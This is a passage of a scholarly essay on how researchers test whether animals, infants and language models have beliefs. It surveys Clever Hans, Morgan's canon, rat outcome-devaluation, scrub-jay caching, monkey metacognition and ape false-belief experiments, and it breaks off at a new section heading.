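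*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, the abstract of a 2026 talk that has not been peer reviewed, supports using tests designed for animals and infants to study AI. But it also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, we can't simply reuse the probabilities we would assign to a child. A child who passes one test of understanding will usually pass several related ones, but researchers have to check separately whether a model does too.

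### Palminteri and Wu's defence of behaviour

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) defend a "behavioural inference principle", according to which we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They object to the common demand that an AI system carry out the same computations as a conscious brain to count as conscious. Scientists don't agree on what those computations are, and can't read them directly from brains or large networks. Psychologists had to agree on behavioural signs of consciousness before they could look for the processes behind it.

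They express the principle using Bayes' theorem. They set the prior at 1 for other people, which is why we need so little evidence from someone who can barely move. They make it very high for other primates, lower for molluscs and arthropods (the group that includes insects), and low for language models, which differ greatly from us physically. The same behaviour can therefore justify different conclusions about different systems.

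They answer the gaming problem by taking into account how probable the behaviour would be as a result of training, and by calling for tests designed to detect the process in question. This is the right kind of answer, but they don't identify a test that would work for consciousness. They suggest looking at context-sensitive conversation and problem-solving across varied domains, but a sceptic could attribute success in either to training.

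Palminteri and Wu think that current language models are very likely not conscious. They say the models start afresh with each interaction, can adopt any number of personas on command, don't integrate several senses, and have no bodies. Some of these reasons matter little for belief. For example, a person who forgets every conversation still believes things during each one. The personas matter more, because a state that changes whenever someone asks the system to play another part is not a good candidate for a belief that guides action.

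The principle extends easily to belief, since it covers any hidden process that might explain behaviour. It may work better for belief than for consciousness. The prior need not be so low, because physical differences matter less if functionalism is true. People also agree more about what a believer should do than about what a conscious being should do. Researchers can also roughly estimate how often a system without beliefs would pass a test by giving the same test to a simple program that only counts which words tend to follow which. If the program does nearly as well as the language model, the test is a poor test of belief.

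## Experiments on what animals themselves believe and know

Psychologists who study animals make a comparison like the one between a language model and a far simpler program. They look for a simple mechanism that would let an animal pass a test without having the belief in question. The most famous case where they found one involved a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed able to do arithmetic. If someone asked Hans to add two numbers, he tapped out the sum with a hoof. Von Osten believed in the horse's abilities, and Hans answered other people's questions when von Osten was away. A committee that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery.

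The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by changing one condition at a time. In some trials he whispered one number to Hans and von Osten whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans then nearly always got it wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst next watched the questioners. After asking a question they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number they relaxed and raised their heads slightly, and he stopped. The questioners were unaware of these movements. Pfungst could even set Hans tapping by leaning forward without asking anything.

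When Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, he was very likely to answer correctly whether or not he could add, so his correct answers were hardly evidence that he could. Pfungst tested him in conditions where adding and responding to the questioner's cues would produce different results. The results counted against the claim that Hans could add, but left open whether he had other beliefs, such as that tapping would earn him a carrot.

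### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed his canon, a preference for explaining behaviour by lower mental faculties. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched Tony poke his head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to be under the latch, and Tony then took weeks to open the gate reliably. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

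Morgan's canon makes more sense as a correction for bias than as a preference for simpler explanations. People see minds very readily, as they did in Heider and Simmel's film of triangles. Many people defend the canon on grounds of simplicity, but Morgan didn't, because the simplest explanation of a clever dog is often that it thinks as we do. A long list of separate habits, each introduced to explain one result, is also not obviously simpler than a single belief that explains all the results. And a rule that always corrects in the same direction can overcorrect. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to see humanlike traits in animals that have them, and Sober's argument from shared ancestry sometimes favours the "higher" explanation.

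The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed that we drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, or neither if it doesn't favour one. This seems right, and it agrees with the comparison of likelihoods. But evidence that separates the explanations is hard to find. Bennett (1990) insists in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that a single episode can't do so and that researchers must study whole classes of sensory inputs. If everything that sends the dog to the door shares a certain sound, the sound may be a trigger. A belief becomes a better explanation if the dog goes to the door when it hears a key in the lock, hears a familiar car or sees somebody get up to draw the bolt, since these have little in common except that they are signs its owner is coming.

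### The rat and the lever

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out what an experiment must show before we explain an action by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on a belief about what it brings about and on a desire for that result. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, write the belief as

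cause(R, access(O))

where R is a response, such as pressing a lever, and O is an outcome, such as a food pellet. The content of the belief is that doing R gives access to O. If a rat believes this and wants O, it is rational for it to do R.

Experimenters can test for the belief by changing what the action brings about, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome. In both cases they check whether the action changes to match. These tests concern how belief combines with desire, the part of belief's functional role that the case of Gene and his umbrella illustrated.

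Christopher Adams and Dickinson had published the classic test of desire, known as outcome devaluation, in 1981. It has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food, such as sugar pellets. They also receive another kind of food, which arrives whatever they do.
2. With the lever out of reach, the rats eat one of the two foods and the experimenters then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Some rats turn against the lever's food and others against the free food.
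3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenters count the presses.

Rats that had developed an aversion to the food they got by pressing the lever pressed it less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

In the third stage, pressing the lever must produce no food. If presses still produced sugar pellets, a rat could press, taste a pellet it now disliked, and press less for that reason. Without food, no press has ever led to anything the rat disliked at the time. To press less, it has to combine two things it learnt on separate occasions: that the lever produces these pellets and that they are nasty.

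The oldest theory of such learning, which Blaisdell (2008) credits to Edward Thorndike, can't easily explain this result. Under Thorndike's law of effect, roughly, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response but is not itself part of that connection. A rat that learnt only in this way would keep pressing the lever until it tasted the bad food there.

Adams found that after much longer training, rats pressed the lever about as often for food they had turned against as for food they still liked. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit, which the sight of the lever set off directly. Similarly, someone who has driven to an office for years may set off towards it on a Saturday even though she knows it is closed. The overtrained rat may still have the information about what the lever does, but that information no longer controls its pressing. Its behaviour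 at the lever looks the same as that of a rat with less training until someone changes the value of the food. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes the standard distinction between responses, which associations can explain, and purposive actions, which normally happen only when they fulfil the agent's purpose.

An animal can fail this kind of test for other reasons. Heyes and Dickinson report that rats that switch from hunger to thirst change how much they press for sugar water only if they have previously had both sugar water and dry pellets while thirsty. Apparently thirst can affect a rat's desire for sugar water only after the rat has found out what sugar water is like when thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rat's pressing had nothing to do with what it wanted.

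The main remaining alternative to explaining the rat's behaviour by belief is that the rat has two associations, one between the press and the pellet and another between the pellet and sickness. The rat might expect pellets after presses, as we expect thunder after lightning, without taking the press to be the cause. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that researchers who treat sensitivity to devaluation as a sign of causal knowledge skip the question of whether the animal understands its action as an intervention.

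In a 2006 study, Blaisdell and others taught rats that a light came before a tone and, separately, before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as though the light must have come on. They looked less if they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever. This is what we should expect if they took the light to be the common cause of tone and food, and knew that the lever, not the light, had caused this particular tone. Critics replied that rats busy with a lever have less time to look for food.

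How much this dispute matters depends on one's theory of belief. A conceptual functionalist can accept that a pair of associations realizes the rat's belief if together they play the right role. A psychofunctionalist who thinks beliefs are structured representations will want to know more about how the rat stores what it has learnt.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria exclude some behaviour that looks purposeful, such as running towards food. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, placed hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight alley with a food cup. As the chick moved, a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If a chick ran 10 centimetres towards the cup, the gap grew by 10 centimetres. It could reach the food only by walking away, because the cup then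 followed and caught up with it. For another 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual. For half of each group, the walls moved with the cup.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and then ten more with the cup standing still.

| What moved, and how far | Success with moving cup | Success with still cup |
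|---|---|---|
| Cup and walls, twice as far as the chick | 22% | 97% |
| Cup only, twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and walls, half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup only, half as far | 99% | 100% |

The chicks' near-perfect results with a still cup show that they wanted the food and could walk to it. But if they ran towards the moving cup because they believed this would bring them to the food, most of them should have learned otherwise over a hundred trials.

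One chick did cope with the moving cup and walls. It sidestepped along the alley with its neck stretched up, apparently watching a piece of glitter tape above the cup, and lowered its head when the tape was in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Hershberger thought it managed this by ignoring the cup. In his view, an ordinary chick intends to make the food look larger, and its legs automatically make the movements that would normally achieve this. If so, a chick could have a goal without any belief about which way to walk.

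Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough for them to keep believing that approaching it works.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that has learnt that a small visual signal comes before food, and pecks at the signal. The experimenters then withhold the food on every trial in which the bird pecks. Since food no longer follows the signal, the pecking dies out. Once the bird stops pecking, food follows the signal again, so the signal becomes attractive again and the pecking resumes. One pigeon went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but getting food this way restored the pecking.

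This is convincing about the pigeon. It less clearly covers the chicks, though some of them behaved similarly. When only the cup moved, chicks first learnt to walk to the right place and wait, but then got worse because they began turning early to lunge at the cup.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can by itself refute a claim about belief, since one can always change an assumption about what else the animal believes or wants. Heyes and Dickinson agree, but they are more worried by the suggestion that an animal's evolutionary history should count in favour of explaining its behaviour by beliefs. Evolution can make a mindless response look sensible in the surroundings where it evolved, as when sunflowers turn towards the sun. They argue that experimenters have to create situations in which the usual response no longer works to tell whether it is mindless or based on beliefs.

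That is a good reason to use strange alleys, but failure in them isn't conclusive. People trace a star badly when they can see their hand only in a mirror, even though they know that the mirror reverses it. The chicks' results are evidence about what controls their running, but their other behaviour might still depend on beliefs.

Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, suggests using philosophical criteria as starting points for research, not as definitions. Similarly, chemists could classify samples of gold by colour, density and hardness before they understood atoms, and then revise the classification as they compared more samples. In response to Stich's worry about the bone, Allen thinks we could eventually put a dog's belief into words by comparing what dogs and people can tell apart, though the sentence might be long-winded.

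### What the jay hid, and when

Rats learn about a lever over many presses, but people also have beliefs about single events, such as where they put their keys last night. Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later, and Nicola Clayton and Dickinson used this behaviour in an experiment published in 1998 to test whether the birds store information about a particular occasion.

The jays hid food in trays of sand. They preferred wax worms to peanuts, but one group had learnt that worms were still fresh after 4 hours and had gone bad after 124 hours, while peanuts kept. In each test the birds hid one food, hid the other 120 hours later in a different place, and searched 4 hours after that. When the worms had been hidden for 4 hours, birds in this group searched mainly where they had hidden worms. When the worms had been hidden for 124 hours, they searched mainly where they had hidden peanuts.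 Other jays, which had never found rotten worms, preferred the worm sites after both delays. Clayton and Dickinson had removed the food and changed the sand before the search, so smell couldn't guide the birds.

To choose in this way, a jay had to combine information about what it had hidden, where, and how long ago with what it had learnt about worms. The experiment therefore tests whether a state formed on one occasion can interact with other stored information and with a preference to guide a later search. One rival explanation is that the jays did not represent time and may have avoided the worms because their memory of hiding them had faded.

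A later experiment by Clayton, Yu and Dickinson (2003) counts against fading memory as a full explanation. After jays had hidden crickets, but before they searched for them, they received new information about how quickly crickets decay, and they changed their searching accordingly. Their memory of hiding the crickets was no older than it would have been without this information, so fading can't explain the change. The jays seem to have combined the old memory with the new information.

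In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005) adapted the jays' task for monkeys, which found a preferred and a less preferred food in a large room. The monkeys remembered which food was where but, unlike the jays, showed no sign of remembering when they had found it. Jays recover perishable food in the wild, so a task that suits them may be a poorer test of a monkey's memory.

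### Declining a test

A student taking an exam may skip a question because she can tell she doesn't remember the answer. Psychologists call this monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. Metacognition goes beyond the basic role of belief, since an animal could believe that food is in the left-hand box without keeping track of how good its memory is.

One of the first animal experiments on metacognition shows how hard the ability is to establish. A dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It could also press a third paddle to swap the trial for an easy one, and it did so mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that the dolphin needn't have felt uncertain. It might have learnt that tones in a certain range seldom brought a reward, used its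 own hesitation as a cue, or pressed the third paddle because it was only weakly drawn to the other two on hard trials.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a design that avoids most of these problems. A monkey saw a picture, and the test after a delay was to pick it out from several others. On two-thirds of trials, after the delay but before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining always earned a less attractive one. On the other third, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they declined when their memory was poor.

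Hampton used new pictures every day, so the monkeys were unlikely to have learnt which pictures were difficult. They chose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they couldn't use their own hesitation over the answers as a cue, and declining didn't compete with answering. On some trials Hampton left out the first picture, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after long delays.

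Sceptics have offered an associative explanation, that monkeys learn through reward to decline memory tests in certain conditions without assessing their memories. Mike Le Pelley argued in 2012 that simple reinforcement learning could account for much of the evidence for metacognition in animals. Hampton mentions that the monkeys may have recognised when they were inattentive, perhaps from their posture. The trials with no picture make this less plausible, because the picture would have had to trigger the attentive state. He tentatively concludes that the monkeys used some private signal of memory.

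The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Hampton allows that an animal could learn to respond to the weakness of its own memory much as it learns to respond to a light. Critics who explain the behaviour as a learned response to that signal would be accepting his main point, but those who explain it as a response to delays or familiar pictures would not. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that later tests with rhesus monkeys confirmed the pattern after long delays and when there was no picture to remember. Tests with pigeons have not reliably produced similar results.

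Even a private signal would not give the monkeys the concept of belief that Davidson required. Hampton considers the possibility of a "memory flag", which would indicate that a memory is present but not what it contains. A monkey could respond to such a flag without understanding that memories can be false.

### Conflicting evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees change their minds in response to evidence because it is better, not merely because it is new. According to the University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), the researchers gave a chimpanzee a clue that food was in one box, then a stronger or weaker clue about a second box. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* gives the sound of a shaken box as an example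 of a weak clue and a direct view of the food as a strong one.

The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched both times, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never have switched. A news summary, Particle.news' *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges*, reports that about 18 of the 20 chimpanzees, all from a sanctuary in Uganda, showed this pattern, and that choices matched the evidence on about 80 per cent of trials. It also describes five experiments and computer modelling designed to distinguish belief revision from simple rules of thumb.

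The chimpanzees could have made these choices by following a simple rule that a box where they have seen food is better than a box that rattles. The final experiment went further by undermining a clue after the chimpanzees had used it. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a chimpanzee that heard something bouncing around in a box and expected food, but then saw the experimenter pull out a stone. In a control condition, the object was a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often when the new information undermined the clue. The researchers found the same pattern when the original clue was visual.

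If the chimpanzees had merely avoided boxes containing inedible things, they should have reacted to the leaf as they did to the stone. They did not, which suggests that they connected the stone with the noise. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence of being aware of why one holds a belief. Jan Engelmann, another of the researchers, contrasts the chimpanzees' ability to scrutinise evidence with unreflective responses such as an amoeba's movement towards food.

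This conclusion goes beyond what is needed to explain the behaviour. A chimpanzee might expect food because of the noise and stop expecting it once the stone accounts for the noise. It would then be revising a belief about the box without thinking about its own reasons, as the dog at the oak might do. The formal model of rational revision doesn't show that chimpanzees think about their reasons either, because animals can make the choices a model predicts without carrying out the model's calculations.

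Even on the more modest interpretation, the chimpanzees have a state that varies with the strength of the evidence, responds to information that undermines that evidence, and guides their search for food. A sceptic could suggest that they had only learnt that stones rattle and that rattling stones don't come with food. Researchers could test this by undermining the clue with an unfamiliar object and letting the chimpanzees discover only afterwards whether it rattles.

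## Experiments on whether animals track what others know

A chimpanzee that leaves a banana alone while a stronger chimpanzee is watching may realise that its rival can see the banana, or it may only have learnt that taking food in front of a stronger animal's face leads to a beating. Both explanations predict that it will wait, but only the first implies that it has a concept of seeing. Any cue the chimpanzee could use to work out what its rival sees could also trigger waiting directly, so behaviour that fits only one explanation is especially hard to find here.

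An animal could have beliefs about food and rivals without any idea that its rivals have beliefs too. Failure in these experiments is therefore evidence that an animal lacks beliefs only if Davidson was right that a believer needs the concept of belief.

### Premack and Woodruff's question

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked, in the title of a paper, whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, short films of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah usually chose that one. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she understood what the person wanted. But she might have chosen what she would have done herself, or matched things that go together, such as sticks and high bananas.

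The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman commented on the paper and proposed a better test, in which the other individual has a false belief. An animal can often predict what someone with a true belief will do just by considering where things are, but when the belief is false, a prediction based on the facts will differ from one based on the belief.

Psychologists first used the idea with children. In the best-known version, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will think the marble is, and the right answer is the basket. (Researchers later gave written stories of this kind to language models.)

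For many years, apes did badly on false-belief tests, which have to be given to them without words. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans gave no reliable sign of passing in a series of earlier experiments. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun with the simpler question of whether apes understand seeing.

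### Begging from people and competing with chimpanzees

In experiments published in 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees hold out a hand to beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. One person might have a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket beside hers, or one might wear a blindfold over her eyes and the other over her mouth. The chimpanzees begged from the two about equally often. They preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but showed no preference when both people turned their backs and one looked over her shoulder. With practice the chimpanzees did better, apparently by learning to choose the person whose face was visible.

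Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello got the opposite result in 2000 by making chimpanzees compete. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant one. Subordinates, which had a small head start, went more often for the piece that only they could see. When the barrier was transparent, they showed no such preference, so they weren't merely drawn to food beside a barrier.

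A second set of experiments, in 2001, varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Subordinates were more willing to go for the food if the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it, or if a different dominant, which had not watched, replaced the one that had.

Hare and his colleagues thought that chimpanzees do better in competition because they often fight over food and others seldom show them where it is. If so, the begging experiments tested their understanding of seeing in an unnatural setting. Povinelli's group repeated part of the competition experiment and did not find the preference. Call and Tomasello's group replied that the preference depends on how far apart the pieces of food are. Because results vary so much with the setting, failing one task is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability.

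### The logical problem

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that even the successes show little. The philosopher Robert Lurz developed the objection, which philosophers call the logical problem:

1. Nobody observes another's seeing directly. An animal that works out what a rival sees must do so from observable cues, such as a clear line from the rival's eyes to the food.
2. To make use of its conclusion, the animal must also expect a rival that sees food to behave in a certain way, such as going for it.
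3. An animal with no concept of seeing could link the same cues directly to the same expected behaviour.
4. The two animals would then act alike in any experiment that supplies those cues.
5. Therefore no such experiment can show that an animal has a concept of seeing.

*Snipping or Editing?* reports how Sober sets out the two hypotheses for the case of a subordinate and a dominant:

- Mindreading: dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind → subordinate's behaviour
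- Behaviour-reading: dominant's behaviour → subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour → subordinate's behaviour

Both chains contain beliefs, so a reader can accept the logical problem and still say that chimpanzees have beliefs. The problem only casts doubt on whether they have beliefs about minds.

Someone who follows Morgan's canon will prefer the second chain because it is shorter, but an explanation with an inner state can be simpler when there are several cues and several responses. Suppose a chimpanzee responds to four signs that a rival can see something, and each sign affects five things it might do, from grabbing food to hiding it. Linking each sign directly to each action takes 4 × 5 = 20 links. If the signs all feed into one inner state that affects all five actions, only 4 + 5 = 9 links are needed. The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued on similar grounds that crediting an animal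 with a state such as "he sees it" can be the simpler explanation. Having fewer links doesn't prove that the inner state is about seeing, since it might represent only a clear line from eyes to food.

### Learning from one's own eyes

In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the logical problem. An animal first tries on two kinds of goggles that look different from outside only in some trivial respect, such as the colour of the rims, and finds that it can see through one kind but not the other. It then interacts with two people, one wearing each kind. It has never watched anyone behave in these goggles, so it can't have learnt how their wearers behave. To treat the two people differently, it would have to apply its own experience of seeing or not seeing to them.

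Chimpanzees have had mixed results in tests of this kind, as Kano, Krupenye and colleagues report in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They did not beg more from someone in a see-through mask than from someone in an opaque one. But when competing for food, they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than from behind one that looked the same but they had seen through.

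Kano and his colleagues combined Heyes's idea with a false-belief test that many of them had worked on before. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) had shown films to 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans and tracked their gaze with a camera. In one film, a man watches someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two places. While the man is gone, the costumed character moves the object and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches midway between the two places. The apes tended to look at the place where he would falsely believe the object was, although they had seen it taken away.

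Heyes suggested that features of the film that had nothing to do with minds might have guided where the apes looked. Krupenye and his colleagues responded by showing apes a control film with inanimate objects, and the apes did not show the same pattern. But the apes could still have been using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

In the 2019 experiment, an experimenter showed each ape a barrier covered in white cloth and moved food and other objects behind it. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. For the other 24 it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through up close. A day or so later, all the apes watched the same film. This time the man ducked behind the barrier instead of leaving, while Kong, the character in the ape costume, moved the object and then removed it.

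The experimenters scored the apes' looking during the six seconds in which the man reached between the boxes:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) ÷ (time on first box + time on second box)

The first box is the one where the man saw Kong put the object. An ape that looked at it for three seconds and at the other box for one would score (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked significantly longer at the first box. Those that had seen through it showed no reliable preference, which makes sense if they thought the man knew that both boxes were empty.

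The design is ingenious because both groups saw the same film, but the data are less impressive. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The groups differed in looking time but not in which box they looked at first. The p-value for looking time was 0.033, so a difference at least that large would occur about three times in a hundred if the barriers had no effect. Correcting for the researchers' use of two measures lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the result does not meet. However, the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, and earlier work had found looking time to be the steadier measure.

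Even if the result is sound, a more elaborate rule could explain it. The apes might have learnt that one cloth blocks a line of sight and then applied a rule that people search where they last had an unobstructed line to the object. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not exclude this. They quote a reply by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks, who had done a similar experiment with children, that an animal has already learnt something psychological if it learns how a barrier affects its own seeing and applies this to others.

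Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill offer an explanation midway between a rule and a full concept of belief. On their account, a simple system can record where someone last encountered an object and predict that she will go there, without representing how she thinks of the object. The system should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is. For example, a woman may see a coat that is red outside and blue inside, and take it for two coats. Predicting what she will do requires tracking how the coat appears to her. Davidson's question about the oak and the oldest tree in sight also concerned the difference between an object and how someone thinks of it. Experimenters could test whether apes track this difference by using objects that look different from different sides.

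### The toddlers who did not look

The eye-tracking method came from research on infants. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and her colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in anticipation towards where an actor falsely believed an object was, well before children can answer questions about Sally correctly. Later attempts to repeat this have often failed. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) did not replicate the anticipatory-looking result with 66 two-year-olds, though other measures in the same study showed some sensitivity to beliefs. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concludes that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

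The largest study, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues' (2025) *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, used an easier test, comparing films in which an agent did or did not know where something was. The eye movements of 703 adults differed depending on whether the agent knew, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. The paper was still a preprint in 2025, but a journal had accepted the study's plan in advance (Zimmer, 2025, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*), which makes it unlikely that the researchers chose their analysis to suit the data.

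These failures don't refute the ape studies. Some replications with people succeeded only when the right answer was also the last place the object had been, so children may have been staring at that place out of habit. Both ape studies included films in which the last place was the wrong answer, and the apes looked at the right place instead, so this habit can't explain their success. The apes also watched a fight with a man in an ape suit, which may have held their attention better than the films made for toddlers.

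On the other hand, a method that fails to detect the difference between knowledge and ignorance in hundreds of toddlers is evidently noisy, and noisy methods with small samples often produce results that fail to replicate. Some of the same researchers also worked on both ape studies. A Japanese team reported a similar gaze bias in macaques in 2020, which helps a little, but a large replication with apes by a different group would help more.

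### Pointing for someone who did not see

An animal has nothing to gain or lose by looking at a screen. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, instead gave bonobos a reason to act on what a partner knew. A bonobo sat across a table from a man while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. The barrier between the man and the cups had a window on some trials, so he could watch, and was opaque on others. After the second experimenter removed the barrier, the man said "Hmm, where is the [item]?" and waited ten seconds before choosing a cup. The bonobo got the food only if the man found it.

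The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the man had not seen where the food went. The odds of their pointing when he had seen were about 0.29 times the odds when he hadn't (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). They usually pointed to the right cup. One bonobo also took a control test in which the man was sometimes absent. It pointed less when nobody was there, so it was not merely reaching for the food.

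Only three bonobos, all male, took part, with 24 trials of each kind. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect, and that a study with more individuals would be welcome. Results from so few animals can show that an ability is possible for bonobos, but not that it is common. One of the three was Kanzi, known for learning to communicate with people by pointing to symbols on a keyboard, so his upbringing was not typical.

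Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, explains the result by reward. Before the test, the bonobos had many trials in which the man watched the food go under a cup and then handed it over whether or not they pointed. The trials with a window were much like these. On trials with an opaque barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got food only about a third of the time, because the man had to guess. The bonobos could therefore have learnt when pointing would help them get food without considering what he knew. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos' pointing changed through learning during the test, which counts against part of this explanation, but the bonobos could have learnt earlier, from the practice trials or from years with human keepers. One could check by giving bonobos two barriers that look identical, after they have learnt that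 only one can be seen through, as in Kano's experiment.

That wouldn't answer Royka and Santos (2025), who argue in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* that the bonobos may have had no view about the man's state of mind. They imagine a prisoner in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but bangs on the glass and points to the key anyway, because it might help. Likewise, a bonobo might recognise when the man knows where the food is, and otherwise just point. A bonobo that represented his ignorance would expect something of him because he is ignorant. For example, it might be surprised if he went straight to the right one of fifty hiding places.

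In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye say that the bonobos may have pointed because they expected the man to miss the food, which would be an expectation of the required kind. But they agree that their experiment can't by itself rule out the other interpretation. This disagreement is narrower than the one over begging. Both sides think that bonobos register when someone knows something, but they disagree about whether bonobos also register when someone doesn't.

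### Knowledge without belief?

If Royka and Santos are right, apes may fit a broader theory. Although knowledge involves belief, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue in *Knowledge before Belief* (2021) that understanding what others know comes before understanding what they believe. On their view, non-human primates represent what others know but not what they believe, and children come to understand knowledge first.

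In experiments on where rhesus monkeys expect people to reach, the monkeys look longer, as if surprised, when a person who has watched fruit go into one box reaches into the other. But if the fruit is moved to the other box while she can't see it, they seem to have no expectation about where she will reach. An animal that represented her false belief should expect her to reach into the first box.

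In a more telling variation by Daniel Horschler and colleagues, the fruit leaves its box and returns while the person can't see. Her belief about where it is remains true, but only by luck, since the fruit might as easily have gone elsewhere. The monkeys no longer seem to expect her to find it. Phillips and colleagues take this to suggest that the monkeys track something closer to knowledge than to true belief.

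The ape eye-tracking studies are the most direct evidence against this theory, though their strength depends on how serious the doubts about the method are. The helping experiment in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* also favours some grasp of belief, because apes behaved differently towards a person who had a false belief about an object's location and a person who knew where it was. But this difference may show only that the apes noticed who knew the location. A test of belief should also include someone who does not know where the object is but has no false belief about it.

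Bender and Gatewood, in *Knowledge is belief*, object to the theory itself because they think knowledge and belief are not distinct categories. Their objection has some force if the argument depends on a sharp human concept of knowledge. The monkeys might have a much thinner notion, such as being in touch with an object until it moves unobserved. Townrow and Krupenye mention a proposal of this kind by Alia Martin and Laurie Santos, who call such states "awareness relations". It would explain why the monkeys lose their expectation when the fruit moves out and back, without assuming that they understand luck. The objection is less of a problem for the finding that monkeys expect something of a person who has seen and nothing of one who hasn't.

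The possibility that animals track what others know without tracking what they believe also matters for Davidson's argument. If monkeys distinguish people who have seen the fruit from people who haven't, they have some understanding of other points of view, though perhaps no idea that a point of view can be false. Davidson would say that this is not enough for having beliefs. But it is a sizeable part of the contrast between a subject and an objective world that he thought only language could provide.

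### Whether animals pose a special problem

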